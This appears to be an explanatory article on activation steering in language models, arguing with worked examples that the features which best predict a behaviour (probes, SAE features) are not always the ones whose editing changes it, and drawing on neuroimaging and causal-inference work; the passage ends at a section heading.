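# Choosing what to steer in a language model: features that predict a behaviour versus features that change it

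## What do detecting a behaviour and steering it involve?

Activation steering changes what a language model writes by editing the numbers the model computes while it runs, without changing its trained weights. To make a chatbot refuse dangerous requests more often, or flatter its users less, someone can look for an internal quantity connected with that behaviour and increase or decrease it. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, describe as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour. Detection means reading the same internal numbers, without changing them, to tell whether a behaviour or a topic is present. Steering usually starts from detection, since the natural quantity to change is one that rises when the behaviour appears.

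The steering benchmark *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) traces the idea of steering a model with vectors to computer vision. In 2016, Larsen and colleagues extracted vectors for visual attributes from an image network and used them to alter the pictures it generated. Subramani and colleagues proposed steering vectors for language models in 2022, as an alternative to retraining that needs less computation, and interpretability researchers began using them for AI safety in late 2023.

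### How an activation passes through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position predicts the next one. In a transformer, the standard design, each token starts as a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in the largest. The vector then goes through a stack of layers, each containing a set of attention heads and a feed-forward network, or MLP. As *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) explains, each head gathers information from the current and earlier positions and adds it to the vector at the current position. The MLP, whose units are called neurons, processes each position separately.

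Neither part overwrites the vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the main pathway as a running sum, the residual stream. Every head and every MLP computes something from the current vector and adds its result. If h₀ is the starting vector and Δₖ is everything that layer k adds, then after layer ℓ

h_ℓ = h₀ + Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ_ℓ

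After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an output matrix to give each token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

An activation is the vector h at one layer and one token position. A direction is another vector w with the same number of entries, usually scaled to length 1. Researchers read a direction by projecting the activation onto it, which means multiplying matching entries and adding up the products, written w·h. They write with a direction by adding a multiple of it to the activation, which changes h to h + αw. For example, if an activation had only two entries, (2.5, 4), and w were (1, 0), the reading would be 2.5. Adding 3w would change the activation to (5.5, 4) and raise the reading by exactly 3, to 5.5.

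The reading always changes this way because it is arithmetic, but the text may not change accordingly. The altered vector feeds into all the later layers and into the heads at later positions that draw on it, and the text depends on what they compute from it. Steering along a direction therefore assumes the linear representation hypothesis, which *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) states as the idea that models encode high-level concepts as directions in activation space.

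### Three kinds of steering target

Some targets are directions learned from labelled examples. The simplest is the difference-in-means direction (also called DiffMean or mass-mean), which is the average activation over examples that show the behaviour minus the average over examples that do not.

v = μ₊ − μ₋

Methods differ in which tokens they record activations from. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, record them at the answer token of a two-choice question, once with the answer that matches the behaviour and once with the other answer. Wu and colleagues record them at every token of a longer response.

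A linear probe is a classifier, usually logistic regression, that predicts the label from the activation:

p(behaviour present) = sigmoid(w·h + b)

The sigmoid function maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b to reduce the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probe gives less probability to the true label. The learned w is a direction, so one can add it to an activation just as one adds v. But training only adjusts w to tell the two groups apart, without ever adding it to an activation.

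Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find directions without labels. Individual neurons often mix unrelated concepts, and a single concept may spread over many neurons. An SAE is a separate small network that tries to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, give the standard pair of equations, here with h for the activation:

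a = f(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec a + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, produces a long list a with one number per dictionary entry. The function f and a penalty during training keep nearly all of those numbers at zero. The second line, the decoder, rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the original activation. Feature i, also called a latent, has two directions. Its encoder direction, row i of W_enc, determines when the feature is active. Its decoder direction dᵢ, column i of W_dec, is what the feature adds to the sum that forms ĥ, in proportion to aᵢ.

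Since the features are learned without labels, someone has to work out afterwards what each one stands for. The common method is to have a language model write a short description from the texts on which the feature is most active, so the description covers what activates the feature. Another method, the logit lens, applies the model's final normalisation to an internal vector, multiplies the result by the output matrix, and lists the highest-scoring tokens. Applied to dᵢ, it indicates what the feature might do by showing which tokens it would promote if its direction went straight to the output, skipping the layers in between.

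To steer with a feature, one can add its decoder direction to the activation, or clamp the feature, which means setting it to a chosen value c. If the part of the activation that the SAE failed to capture is put back afterwards, clamping amounts to

h ← h + (c − aᵢ)dᵢ

Arad and colleagues raise aᵢ by a multiple of the largest feature value at that point and pass on the rebuilt activation, without adding back the part of the original activation that the SAE didn't capture. The intervention therefore includes the SAE's reconstruction error, which is unrelated to the concept.

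The remaining targets are parts of the model itself, namely attention heads, neurons and whole layers. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses heads and MLP neurons as its basic units of intervention because each adds a separate term to the residual stream. A researcher can scale that term or add a steering direction to it. Two other operations, ablation and activation patching, serve mainly as tests. Ablation removes the contribution of a component or direction by setting it to zero or to an average value. Activation patching copies an internal value from one run of the model into another and measures the change in output. For example, a researcher might run "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the city of" and "The Brooklyn Bridge is in the city of", copy one head's output from the first run into the second, and measure how much probability moves from New York to San Francisco.

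### Scoring a detector and scoring an intervention

Accuracy and AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) are standard measures of detection. Accuracy is the share of examples that a detector labels correctly. It requires a threshold, a score above which the detector labels an example positive, meaning that it shows the behaviour. Accuracy is misleading when the behaviour is rare, because if one text in a hundred shows it, a detector that labels every text negative is 99% accurate. AUROC needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random positive example scores above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If three positive examples score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two negative ones score 0.5 and 0.1, the positive example scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores,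 so multiplying them all by ten would not change it.

There is less agreement on how to measure steering. The measures that take the least compute use only the next token. Taimeskhanov and colleagues take the probability of a token with steering minus its probability without. Braun and colleagues use questions with two possible answers (for honesty, "Is the sky often blue?", yes or no) and measure how far steering shifts the gap between the two answers' logits. Concepts that no single word captures require a set of tokens. Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, define a concept's expression as the total probability of the tokens that verbalise it. For refusal, these would include "cannot" and "won't".

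None of these measures covers the quality of a whole reply, and a heavily steered model may well repeat one word until it reaches its length limit. Many evaluations therefore have the model generate text. Arad and colleagues count how often a feature's logit-lens tokens appear in the text and check coherence by perplexity, which rises as a second language model gives the text lower probability. Wu and colleagues have a language model score the text separately for the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency.

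All of these scores depend on the steering strength α. Taimeskhanov and colleagues note that the intended behaviour does not emerge if α is too small, and that the model's performance breaks down if it is too large. α has no universal unit, but a useful reference is the natural range, the values that a reading takes on ordinary inputs with no intervention. Wu and colleagues multiply each steering factor by the largest reading on their detection texts, so for a direction of length 1, a factor of 1 raises the reading by that largest value. Two targets compared at one arbitrary α may differ only because that α suits one of them better, so careful comparisons tune the strength for each target separately.

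### One concept from examples to judged text

Wu and colleagues illustrate their data with the Golden Gate Bridge, and their procedure for difference-in-means makes a good specimen of the whole process.

They first collect positive examples by asking GPT-4o-mini to answer 72 ordinary instructions in a way that brings in the bridge. For the negative examples, the model they intend to steer answers another 72 instructions without that request. To find the direction, they run all 144 texts through the model they intend to steer and record the activations at a fixed place. One of the four places they use is the residual stream at layer 10 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google. They then average the activations for each group, take the difference between the averages, and scale it to length 1. Every token in a positive text counts as positive, including words like "the" and "of".

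Then they test the direction as a detector on about 72 new texts per concept. Some are hard negatives, chosen because they use a related word in an unrelated sense. For this concept, a hard negative could be a reply about the card game bridge. The researchers take a reading at each token, combine each text's readings into one score (for example, by taking the largest), and compute an AUROC from the scores.

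Researchers choose the target at this point, before any steering whose results count. They have a choice whenever there is more than one concept, layer or recipe, and in practice there are many candidates. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) points out that the right layer is rarely known in advance, every layer offers both a probe direction and a difference-in-means direction, and an SAE with 16,000 features adds 16,000 more candidates.

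To test steering, Wu and colleagues add α times the direction to the activations while the model answers ten instructions that do not ask for the concept, writing up to 128 tokens for each. They repeat this at 14 steering factors, from 0.2 to 5. The judge marks each reply 0, 1 or 2 for concept, instruction and fluency, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the three marks. This mean gives extra weight to low marks, so 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a reply that names the bridge in every line but is gibberish gets 0. They use five of the instructions to choose the best factor and report its score on the other five.

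### The two selection criteria

Detection-based selection chooses a steering target by how well its activation predicts a label or behaviour. In one of their SAE conditions, Wu and colleagues compute every feature's AUROC on the training texts and steer with the highest-scoring feature. Choosing a feature by its written description is a looser form of detection-based selection, because the description comes from the texts that activate the feature. *IDEEA* (2026) uses the accuracy of a probe on each attention head's output to identify which heads carry the concept and are worth steering. To save computing time, Wu and colleagues also use detection scores to choose training settings, such as the probe's learning rate, even for directions they later steer with.

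Causal selection means choosing a target by the measured or estimated effect of intervening on it. Arad and colleagues amplify a feature while the model processes the neutral opening "In my experience," and measure how much the feature's logit-lens tokens rise in rank and probability. Ablation and activation patching provide the same kind of evidence about heads, neurons and layers. When there are too many candidates to test individually, attribution uses gradients to give a first-order estimate of how much a given intervention would change the output.

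Detection became the usual choice partly because it takes less compute. A single pass over a set of texts measures every feature in an SAE at once, while a direct causal test needs at least one run of the model for each feature.

A monitor, such as a program that watches a deployed model for signs of deception and alerts a person, only needs to detect the behaviour. It works if its reading goes up when the model deceives and stays down otherwise, even if the model's own computation doesn't use the quantity it reads. An intervention has to change what the model writes. A high AUROC doesn't show that steering a feature will do this, because AUROC is measured on runs in which nobody changed anything. The feature that best predicts a behaviour may therefore not be the best one to steer.

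## Why can the best predictor of a behaviour fail to change it?

An activation with only two entries can show why the best predictor of a behaviour may fail to change it. Let the label y be +1 when the behaviour is present and −1 when it is absent, each half of the time. The two entries, c and b, each equal y plus independent Gaussian noise with mean 0. The noise has variance 1 in c and 0.04 in b, so c typically differs from y by about 1 and b by about 0.2. This makes b the better predictor. But the rest of the model uses only c and outputs 3c, so changing b has no effect on the output.

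A researcher now trains a linear classifier to predict y from the two entries. When both groups of examples have Gaussian noise with the same covariance, the most accurate classifier projects the activation onto

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ₊ − μ₋)

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", μ₊ − μ₋ is the difference in means, and Σ is the covariance matrix within each group. The diagonal of Σ holds each entry's variance, and the other cells hold the covariances, which measure how much each pair of entries varies together. Since the noise in c is independent of the noise in b, multiplying by Σ⁻¹ divides each entry's mean difference by its variance. Both entries have a mean difference of 2, from −1 to +1, so the weight on c is 2/1 = 2 and the weight on b is 2/0.04 = 50.

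Logistic regression would learn the same weights from enough data, because the probability that y is +1 is sigmoid(2c + 50b). This classifier mislabels about one example in six million. To steer with it, the researcher scales the weights to length 1 and adds the result to the activation. This raises c by 0.04 and the output by only 0.12. A step of the same length raises the output by 2.12 along the difference-in-means direction and by 3 along c alone, although c alone labels only 84% of the examples correctly.

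| Direction, scaled to length 1 (c, b) | Examples labelled correctly | Change in output for one unit step |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal classifier (0.04, 1.00) | all but about 1 in 6 million | 0.12 |
| b alone (0, 1) | all but about 1 in 3.5 million | 0 |
| Difference in means (0.71, 0.71) | 97.5% | 2.12 |
| c alone (1, 0) | 84% | 3 |

Tuning the steering strength separately for each direction doesn't remove the problem. Moving the average output from −3 to +3 requires a step of length 50 along the classifier, which pushes b from −1 to 49, although its natural range ends a little above 1.5. The difference-in-means direction makes the same change with a step of length 2.8 and moves b only from −1 to +1. An extreme value of b is harmless in this example because nothing uses b. In a language model, other computations may well use the equivalent of b, and the text would probably become incoherent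 long before the behaviour changed.

The effect of steering depends entirely on whether the output is computed from b or c, and the classifier's training data do not contain that information. If the output were 3b instead of 3c, every activation, label, accuracy and AUROC would stay the same, but a unit step along the classifier would raise the output by 3.00, and a step along c would do nothing. Detection-based selection would therefore pick the same direction in both models, even though it is almost the best possible direction when the output is 3b and almost the worst when it is 3c.

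Probes used in practice are often less extreme than the formula because researchers usually add a penalty on large weights. In the formula, a standard penalty adds a constant to every variance. If that constant is 1 in the example, the weights become 1 and 1.92, and a unit step raises the output by 1.38. As the penalty grows, the direction approaches the difference in means. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) compared several ways of computing a concept direction in Gemma 2 9B, a larger version of Gemma-2-2B. It measured cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. The similarity with the difference in means was 0.86 for the logistic regression direction and 0.24 for linear discriminant analysis (LDA), which applies the inverse-covariance formula directly. So in this model a logistic probe would steer in roughly the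 same direction as the difference in means, while an LDA direction would be closer to perpendicular to it. These figures are for one model, and the difference in means came from comparing one concept prompt with 152 neutral words, so other data could give different angles.

### Classifier weights and activation patterns

Brain-imaging researchers ran into the same problem when interpreting classifiers that predict what a person is doing from many recording channels, such as electrodes on the scalp. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, contrast two uses of such recordings. A device that lets a paralysed patient communicate needs an accurate reading of the patient's brain state, while a surgeon about to remove tissue needs to know where a brain function takes place. Classifier weights suit the device,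 but a surgeon who treated a large weight as a sign that the function is there could cut in the wrong place.

In the simplest example, one channel records the signal of interest plus a heartbeat, and a second channel records only the heartbeat. The best classifier subtracts the second channel from the first to cancel the heartbeat, so its weights are 1 and −1. The second channel therefore has as large a weight as the first, although it contains none of the signal.

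They also construct a case where the uninformative channel has the larger weight. The two groups have means of 1.5 and −1.5 in the first channel and a mean of 0 in the second, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The inverse-covariance formula gives the second channel twice the weight of the first. The second channel's own correlation with the label is only 0.04, but including it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the label from 0.83 to 0.92 because it helps remove noise from the first. Unlike the bystander b, the second channel carries no information about y, yet someone who steered along these weights would put four fifths of the step's squared length into it.

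Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter, and distinguish a filter from an activation pattern. The filter w gives the recipe for recovering the label from the channels. The pattern a describes how the recovered quantity shows up in the channels, that is, how much each channel changes when that quantity goes up. For a single classifier, one can convert the filter into the pattern by multiplying it by the covariance matrix of all the data, Σₓ, with the two groups pooled:

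a ∝ Σₓw

In the example with c and b, the label adds 1 to both variances and makes the two entries vary together, so Σₓ has the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1.04). Multiplying Σₓ by the filter (2, 50) gives the pattern (54, 54). Its entries are equal, so it points along the difference in means.

Haufe and colleagues prove more generally that, for classifiers fitted by least squares, including LDA, the pattern is proportional to each channel's covariance with the label. With two groups, the pattern is therefore proportional to the difference in their means. The conversion undoes everything the classifier learned about noise, so a researcher who wants the pattern can subtract one mean from the other without training a classifier. The equivalence is only approximate when the classifier is fitted with a penalty on the weights or with the loss function of logistic regression.

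Haufe and colleagues tested the distinction on 100 simulated datasets with 64 channels, in which a strong distractor overlapped with a weak signal. The weights of an unpenalised logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the signal's true pattern. Penalties raised this to 0.65 or 0.76, depending on their form, but the weights stayed large in a corner of the grid where only the distractor was active. Converting the weights to patterns raised the correlation to between 0.96 and 0.99. A penalty therefore brings the weights closer to the true pattern but doesn't make them a reliable substitute for it.

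This is a reason to prefer the difference in means to a probe as a steering direction. Adding it shifts the activation the way it naturally shifts, on average, when the label changes from −1 to +1. But a pattern describes how the label affects activations, while steering depends on how activations affect the output. The pattern (54, 54) changes the bystander as much as c. If the activation had 99 bystanders like b instead of one, a unit step along the difference in means would raise the output by only 0.3. Adding the full difference would still change c by 2, and so have its full effect on the output, but it would also shift 99 other entries.

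A pattern also cannot separate two processes that occur together. Haufe and colleagues point out that brain processes may be correlated because of how the brain works or because the experimenter chose stimuli that trigger both, and analysing the recordings won't reveal which. Training texts for steering can create the same problem. If every refusal in a dataset follows a question about weapons, the difference in means will reflect both refusal and the topic of weapons.

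Haufe and colleagues briefly discuss optogenetics, in which researchers switch neurons on or off with light and observe what the animal does. This corresponds to steering a language model. Haufe and colleagues note that because the researcher sets the brain activity, interpreting the results requires a model of how behaviour depends on that activity, rather than a model of how the activity reflects an experimental condition.

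### When the label is the model's own output

Replacing the outside label y with the model's own output makes the score measure a relationship with what the model does, but this helps less than one might expect. Suppose y is whether a request is dangerous, and the output is how strongly the model leans towards refusing. Let the output be the average of four entries, each equal to y plus independent noise of variance 1. The bystander b still equals y plus noise of variance 0.04, and the output doesn't use it. Raising any of the four entries by 1 raises the output by 0.25, while raising b has no effect.

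Averaging four causes reduces the variance of their noise to 0.25, so the output follows y more closely than any single cause does. The bystander follows y most closely of all. The correlations with the output are

bystander: 1 / √(1.04 × 1.25) ≈ 0.88

each true cause: 1.25 / √(2 × 1.25) ≈ 0.79

A researcher who ranks the five entries by how well each one alone predicts the behaviour would put the bystander first and steer with it, even though it is the only entry that has no effect on the behaviour.

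Whether a cause or the bystander correlates more strongly with the output depends on the number of causes. A single cause would correlate perfectly with the output, and the bystander would correlate at 0.69. With two causes, each would correlate at 0.87 and the bystander at 0.80. With three or more, the bystander ranks first, and as the number of causes grows, its correlation approaches 0.98 while that of each cause falls towards 0.71. Ranking features by correlation is therefore more likely to find a true cause when the model concentrates a behaviour in a few features than when it spreads the behaviour over many.

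Fitting all five entries together solves the problem in this case, because the list contains every cause. Least squares gives each cause a coefficient of 0.25 and the bystander 0, which are exactly the effects of editing them. If one of the four causes is missing, least squares gives the other three 0.26 each and the bystander 0.22, because the bystander now stands in for the missing cause. Lists of SAE features are normally incomplete in this way, since the SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained and a list from one layer and token position omits features from all other layers and positions.

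*Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging* (Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues, 2015) sets out which causal conclusions such data support. The rules depend on whether the label comes before the brain activity, like a picture shown to a volunteer, or after it, like a movement the volunteer makes. If experimenters choose the pictures at random, any feature that varies with the picture must be an effect of it. Similarly, if the researcher chose the prompts for the y classifier at random, c and b were both effects of the label, but this does not show how either one affects the output.

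When the label is the system's own response, a feature that correlates with it may cause the response, or something else may cause both. Weichwald and colleagues discuss a claim that the amygdala, a brain region involved in emotion, strengthens memory by acting on the hippocampus. The correlations expected under this claim would also appear if hippocampal activity drove both the amygdala and the memory.

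Comparing a feature's correlation with its coefficient in a joint model can tell us a little more. A feature that correlates with the response but adds nothing to the prediction once all the other features are known is not a direct cause. This test rules out the bystander, b, when all four causes are on the list. If one is missing, b does improve the prediction, and we can no longer tell from the test whether b is a direct cause. A joint model can also miss a real cause that affects the output only through a second feature. Such a feature adds nothing to the prediction once the second is known, although editing it would change the output. This could easily happen in a transformer when the list includes features from an early layer and a later one.

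Weichwald and colleagues also derive the rule that a feature independent of the response is not a cause of it, assuming that no two causal paths cancel exactly. The rule is also of little use for a feature that never varies in the data, since a constant feature has no correlation with anything, whatever effect editing it would have. This matters for language models because their activations have so many entries that any practical set of prompts leaves most directions without variation.

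### Two functions that agree on every natural activation

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general limit on using observational quantities to determine the first-order effect of an edit. A quantity is observational if it depends only on the activations that ordinary prompts produce and the outputs that go with them, as correlations, differences in means, probe coefficients and rank tests do. The first-order effect is the change in output predicted from the gradient, which lists how fast the output changes with each entry of the activations.

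The argument already works with two prompts. Suppose that their activations are (1, 1) and (3, 1), and that the rest of the model returns the first entry, so the outputs are 1 and 3. Another function could return

first entry + 5 × (second entry − 1)

The second entry is 1 on both prompts, so the added term is zero and the outputs are again 1 and 3. No score computed from these activations and outputs can distinguish the two functions. But adding (0, 1) to the activation leaves the first function's output unchanged and raises the second's by 5. If the 5 were −5, the same edit would lower the output by 5, and any other number would fit the data equally well, so the data don't determine the size or sign of the effect.

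For the general case, write F for the function that the rest of the model computes from the activation, and x₁ for any one natural activation. Guo and colleagues consider the alternative function

F′(x) = F(x) + ζ·(x − x₁)

where ζ is a vector perpendicular to every difference between two natural activations. For a natural activation x, the term x − x₁ is such a difference, so ζ·(x − x₁) is zero and F′ agrees with F. After an edit u, the two functions respond differently by ζ·u. If u is not an exact combination of differences between natural activations, one can choose ζ to make this number anything at all. In that case no observational score fixes the size or the sign of the edit's effect.

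How much this matters depends on how much of the space natural activations cover. Activations from n prompts can vary in at most n − 1 independent directions, often far fewer than the residual stream has dimensions. Guo and colleagues compare prompts within groups that share a task, an answer and a token count. In the data they use to measure effects, each group has at most eleven prompts, so its natural variation covers at most ten directions. In the median case, nearly the whole length of a steering edit lay outside those directions.

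More prompts could cover more directions, and Guo and colleagues say that a narrow sample does not show that the full range of possible prompts is narrow. If natural activations varied in every direction, the proposition would no longer apply. Similarly, the noise in the example with four causes let least squares recover their effects from a complete list. Even with more data of this kind, the effects of large edits would remain uncertain, because a large edit can move an activation well beyond the values that any prompt produces, where the recorded outputs give no information about F.

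The alternative functions may also not be realistic. The proof needs the set of candidate functions to include F plus a linear term, but a trained transformer is a single fixed function. Assuming that F is smooth doesn't rule out the alternatives, because a linear term adds no curvature. Someone who knows the model's weights can rule them out, but the scores don't provide that knowledge.

### Three reasons why a probe gives the wrong size

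A correlation ranks features without predicting how much an edit will change the output. To compare detection with intervention on one scale, Guo and colleagues fit a least-squares regression of the output on the feature's reading. They multiply its slope by the average change that the edit makes to the reading, and call the result the probe-implied change. Against it they set the attribution, the first-order effect averaged over prompts. The target of the regression has to be the model's own output, so a probe for a human label such as "correct answer" must first be refitted. The gap then splits exactly into three parts:

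probe-implied change − attribution = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit–gradient covariance

The Stein residual arises because a regression slope compares outputs across different prompts, whereas the gradient measures how the output responds near each prompt. For example, suppose an activation has a single entry x, which is −1 on half of the prompts and 1 on the rest, and the output is x³. The output rises by 2 as x rises by 2, so the slope is 1, but the gradient is 3x², which is 3 at both points. For an edit that adds 1 to x, the probe implies a change of 1 and the attribution is 3, so the residual is −2. The slope can also be larger than the gradient. If a model gives a word a probability near 0 on one group of prompts and near 1 on another, the slope between the groups is steep even though small edits to the activations in either group barely change the probability. The residual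 is zero when the output is a linear function of the activation. It is also zero when the activations are Gaussian, by a result that the statistician Charles Stein published in 1981.

The omitted-variable term explains why a bystander can predict the output without affecting it. On natural prompts, a change in one entry usually comes with changes in others, so the probe's slope includes the effects of all of them. An edit changes only its target. In the example with four causes, a prompt whose b is higher by 1 has, on average, 0.96 more of each cause and an output that is 0.96 higher. A probe on b therefore has a slope of 0.96, but the true effect of raising b is 0, so the omitted-variable term accounts for the whole slope.

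SAE features that split one concept between them can produce the same error, because they tend to be active together. Token positions can also mislead a probe, but they make it underestimate the effect of an ablation rather than overestimate it. If the probe reads a feature only at the last token and the feature is active only at earlier tokens, the reading implies that ablating it would change nothing, even when the ablation would have a large effect.

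Finally, the edit–gradient covariance is nonzero when the size of the edit and the model's sensitivity to it vary together across prompts. Adding a fixed steering vector makes the same edit on every prompt, so the covariance is zero. Ablating an SAE feature removes whatever activation the feature has, which may be large on a few prompts and zero on the others. Suppose the activation x is 0 on half of the prompts and 2 on the rest, and the output is x²/4. Ablation changes x by 0 or −2, an average of −1. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2, so the probe's slope is 0.5 and it implies an average output change of −0.5. The gradient is 0 where the edit is 0 and 1 where the edit is −2, so the average first-order effect is −1. Multiplying the average edit by the average gradient gives only −0.5, because the large edits fall on the prompts where the model is sensitive. Clamping a feature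 can have the same problem, since that edit also depends on the feature's current activation.

### What gradients and interventions add

Neuroscientists can rarely set brain activity to a chosen value, so Haufe, Weichwald and their colleagues put a lot of effort into working out what recordings alone can support. A researcher who has a language model's weights can edit any activation and run the model again. One backward pass, the calculation that also provides gradients for training, gives the gradient of an output with respect to every entry of the activation. In the first example that gradient is (3, 0), which shows that b has no effect on the output. The non-identification result therefore limits what detection scores can establish on their own. Researchers can still learn the effects of steering by editing activations, and the result doesn't apply to scores that include gradients.

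Detection scores may still be informative in practice, because two quantities can be strongly correlated across real features even if neither determines the other. One reason to expect some correlation is that training rewards a model for using whatever helps to predict the next token, and a cleaner signal such as b would often help more than a noisy one such as c. But the model may use the information before the layer where b appears, or b may be a by-product of a computation that serves another purpose. How strongly the later layers respond to a given direction differs between models and behaviours, so it has to be measured. Guo and colleagues still recommend discovery scores for finding candidate features. In their experiments, one such score selected sets with larger ablation effects than attribution did on one of four models, Gemma-2-2B.

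Attribution can misjudge large edits because the gradient describes only the effect of small ones. When the output is x³, adding 1 to activations of −1 and 1 raises the output by 1 and by 7, an average of 4, but the attribution is 3. For the ablation with output x²/4, the output falls from 1 to 0 on half of the prompts and stays at 0 on the others, so the average change is −0.5. The probe implied this value, while the attribution of −1 is twice the actual size. A gradient can identify a feature that predicts a behaviour without affecting it, and this takes little compute. To find the effect of a large edit, however, a researcher has to apply that edit at the intended strength and measure what the model does.

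## What determines whether moving along a direction changes the output?

A backward pass shows that editing the bystander b has no effect, but it gives only one number for each edit and doesn't explain its size. Shafran and Geva split the first-order effect of an edit into three factors. Capacity is how much the edit changes the model's output in any way. Responsiveness is how easily the concept's probability can change in the current context. Alignment is how far the change in output favours the concept's tokens over other tokens. The effect is the product of all three, so a direction that detects a concept well will still steer badly if any factor is close to zero.

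### From an edited activation to a change in probability

Let p be the model's next-token probabilities, and let r be a list with a 1 for each token that verbalises the concept and a 0 for every other token. The concept's expression is then r·p, the total probability of the tokens that verbalise it.

Adding a vector v to the activation h first changes the logits z. For a small edit,

Δz ≈ Jv

The Jacobian J has one row per token and one column per entry of h. Each cell holds the rate at which that token's logit changes with that entry, through all the layers after the edit. After the softmax, the probability of token i changes by approximately

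Δpᵢ ≈ pᵢ × (Δzᵢ − average Δz)

where the average weights each token by its probability. A token gains probability only if its logit rises by more than the average, and its gain is proportional to the probability it already has. Adding up the changes for the concept's tokens gives the covariance of r and Jv, with the same weights. A covariance is always the product of two standard deviations and a correlation, so

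r·Δp ≈ σ(Jv) × σ(r) × Corr(r, Jv)

These are capacity, responsiveness and alignment, in that order.

Responsiveness is √(P(1 − P)), where P is the total probability of the concept's tokens. Suppose the next token is "cannot" with probability 0.2, "sure" with 0.5 and "the" with 0.3, and "cannot" is the only refusal token. Then P for refusal is 0.2, and responsiveness is √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.4.

| Change in the logits of "cannot", "sure", "the" | Capacity | Responsiveness | Alignment | First-order change in refusal |
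|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.5, 0, 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.080 |
| +0.05, 0, 0 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 1 | +0.008 |
| 0, +0.3, −0.5 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, +0.5, 0 | 0.25 | 0.40 | −0.5 | −0.050 |

The edit with the largest capacity only moves probability from "the" to "sure", so it doesn't change the probability of refusal. Raising only the logit for "sure" makes refusal less likely by making a competing token more likely. An edit that raised all three logits by the same amount would have zero capacity, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits.

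A token's probability P responds most to a change in its logit when P is 0.5. If P were 0.001, raising the logit of "cannot" by 0.5 would add only 0.0005 to its probability instead of 0.08. Raising the logit also has little effect when P is close to 1, because P can hardly rise further.

### Capacity is high in only a few directions

Shafran and Geva measured the factors in four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. They edited the residual stream at about 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 95% of each model's depth. Their 50 concepts include expressions of trust and geographic locations. For each concept, GPT-4.1-mini completed 304 openings, such as "The main takeaway is", with text that showed the concept. It also wrote one ordinary completion of each opening. Shafran and Geva used these sentences to compute a difference-in-means direction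 and a linear probe for every concept and layer.

Capacity depends on the edit and the context but not on the concept. Its square is vᵀGv, where

G = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J

The matrix in brackets is the Fisher information matrix of the softmax, which describes how sensitive the output probabilities are to the logits. Multiplying by J on both sides turns it into a sensitivity to the activation. G also predicts the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, between the outputs without and with the edit:

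KL ≈ ½α²vᵀGv

Shafran and Geva tested this by steering along 64 random directions at strengths from 0.3 to 128. The predicted divergence stayed close to the measured divergence, and directions with low predicted capacity had little effect on the output.

Capacity was very uneven across directions. The eigenvectors of G are perpendicular directions, and the eigenvalue of each is the squared capacity along it. To estimate how many of these directions matter, Shafran and Geva divide the square of the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their squares. If ten eigenvalues were equal and the rest were zero, the result would be 10. The median was 23.3 for Qwen, 24.8 for Gemma, 30.1 for Mistral and 47.2 for Llama, or about 1% of the dimensions of the residual stream. The estimate ranged from 8 to 13 in early layers and from 37 to 97 in late layers. The directions with high capacity also differed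 between contexts.

This count can be low even when there are many weak directions. One eigenvalue of 100 and a thousand eigenvalues of 0.01 give a count of 1.2, although the thousand weak directions account for 9% of the sum of the eigenvalues. A direction outside the sensitive subspace therefore has low but not necessarily zero capacity, and a long enough step along it could still change the output.

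At equal length, the difference-in-means directions had 90.4% more capacity than random directions and 26.4% more than the probes. The probes had 37.6% more than random directions. The 26.4% and 37.6% differences don't compound to 90.4%, probably because each figure comes from a separate median. One likely reason the probes had less capacity than the difference-in-means directions is that some of a probe's weights cancel noise, and those weights may lie along directions that don't affect the rest of the model.

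This deficit is small, and for small edits a researcher could make up for it by steering 26% harder. Capacity matters more when it is so low that the necessary step takes the activation far outside its natural range, as with the classifier in the two-entry example.

### Responsiveness limits every direction

Responsiveness doesn't depend on v, so choosing a better direction cannot improve it. To see how much responsiveness limits real steering, Shafran and Geva steered with difference-in-means and random directions at increasing strengths and recorded which tokens gained probability. At strengths that kept average fluency, as judged by a language model, at 0.8 or more out of 1, about 94.5% of the gains went to tokens already among the most probable 2.5% of the vocabulary.

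This limit is looser than it may seem. Gemma-2's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the top 2.5% contains about 6,400, and many concepts will have a few tokens among them. Random directions gave the same pattern, which supports the view that the limit comes from the context but also means the measure cannot distinguish a good steering direction from a useless one.

### Alignment depends on the context

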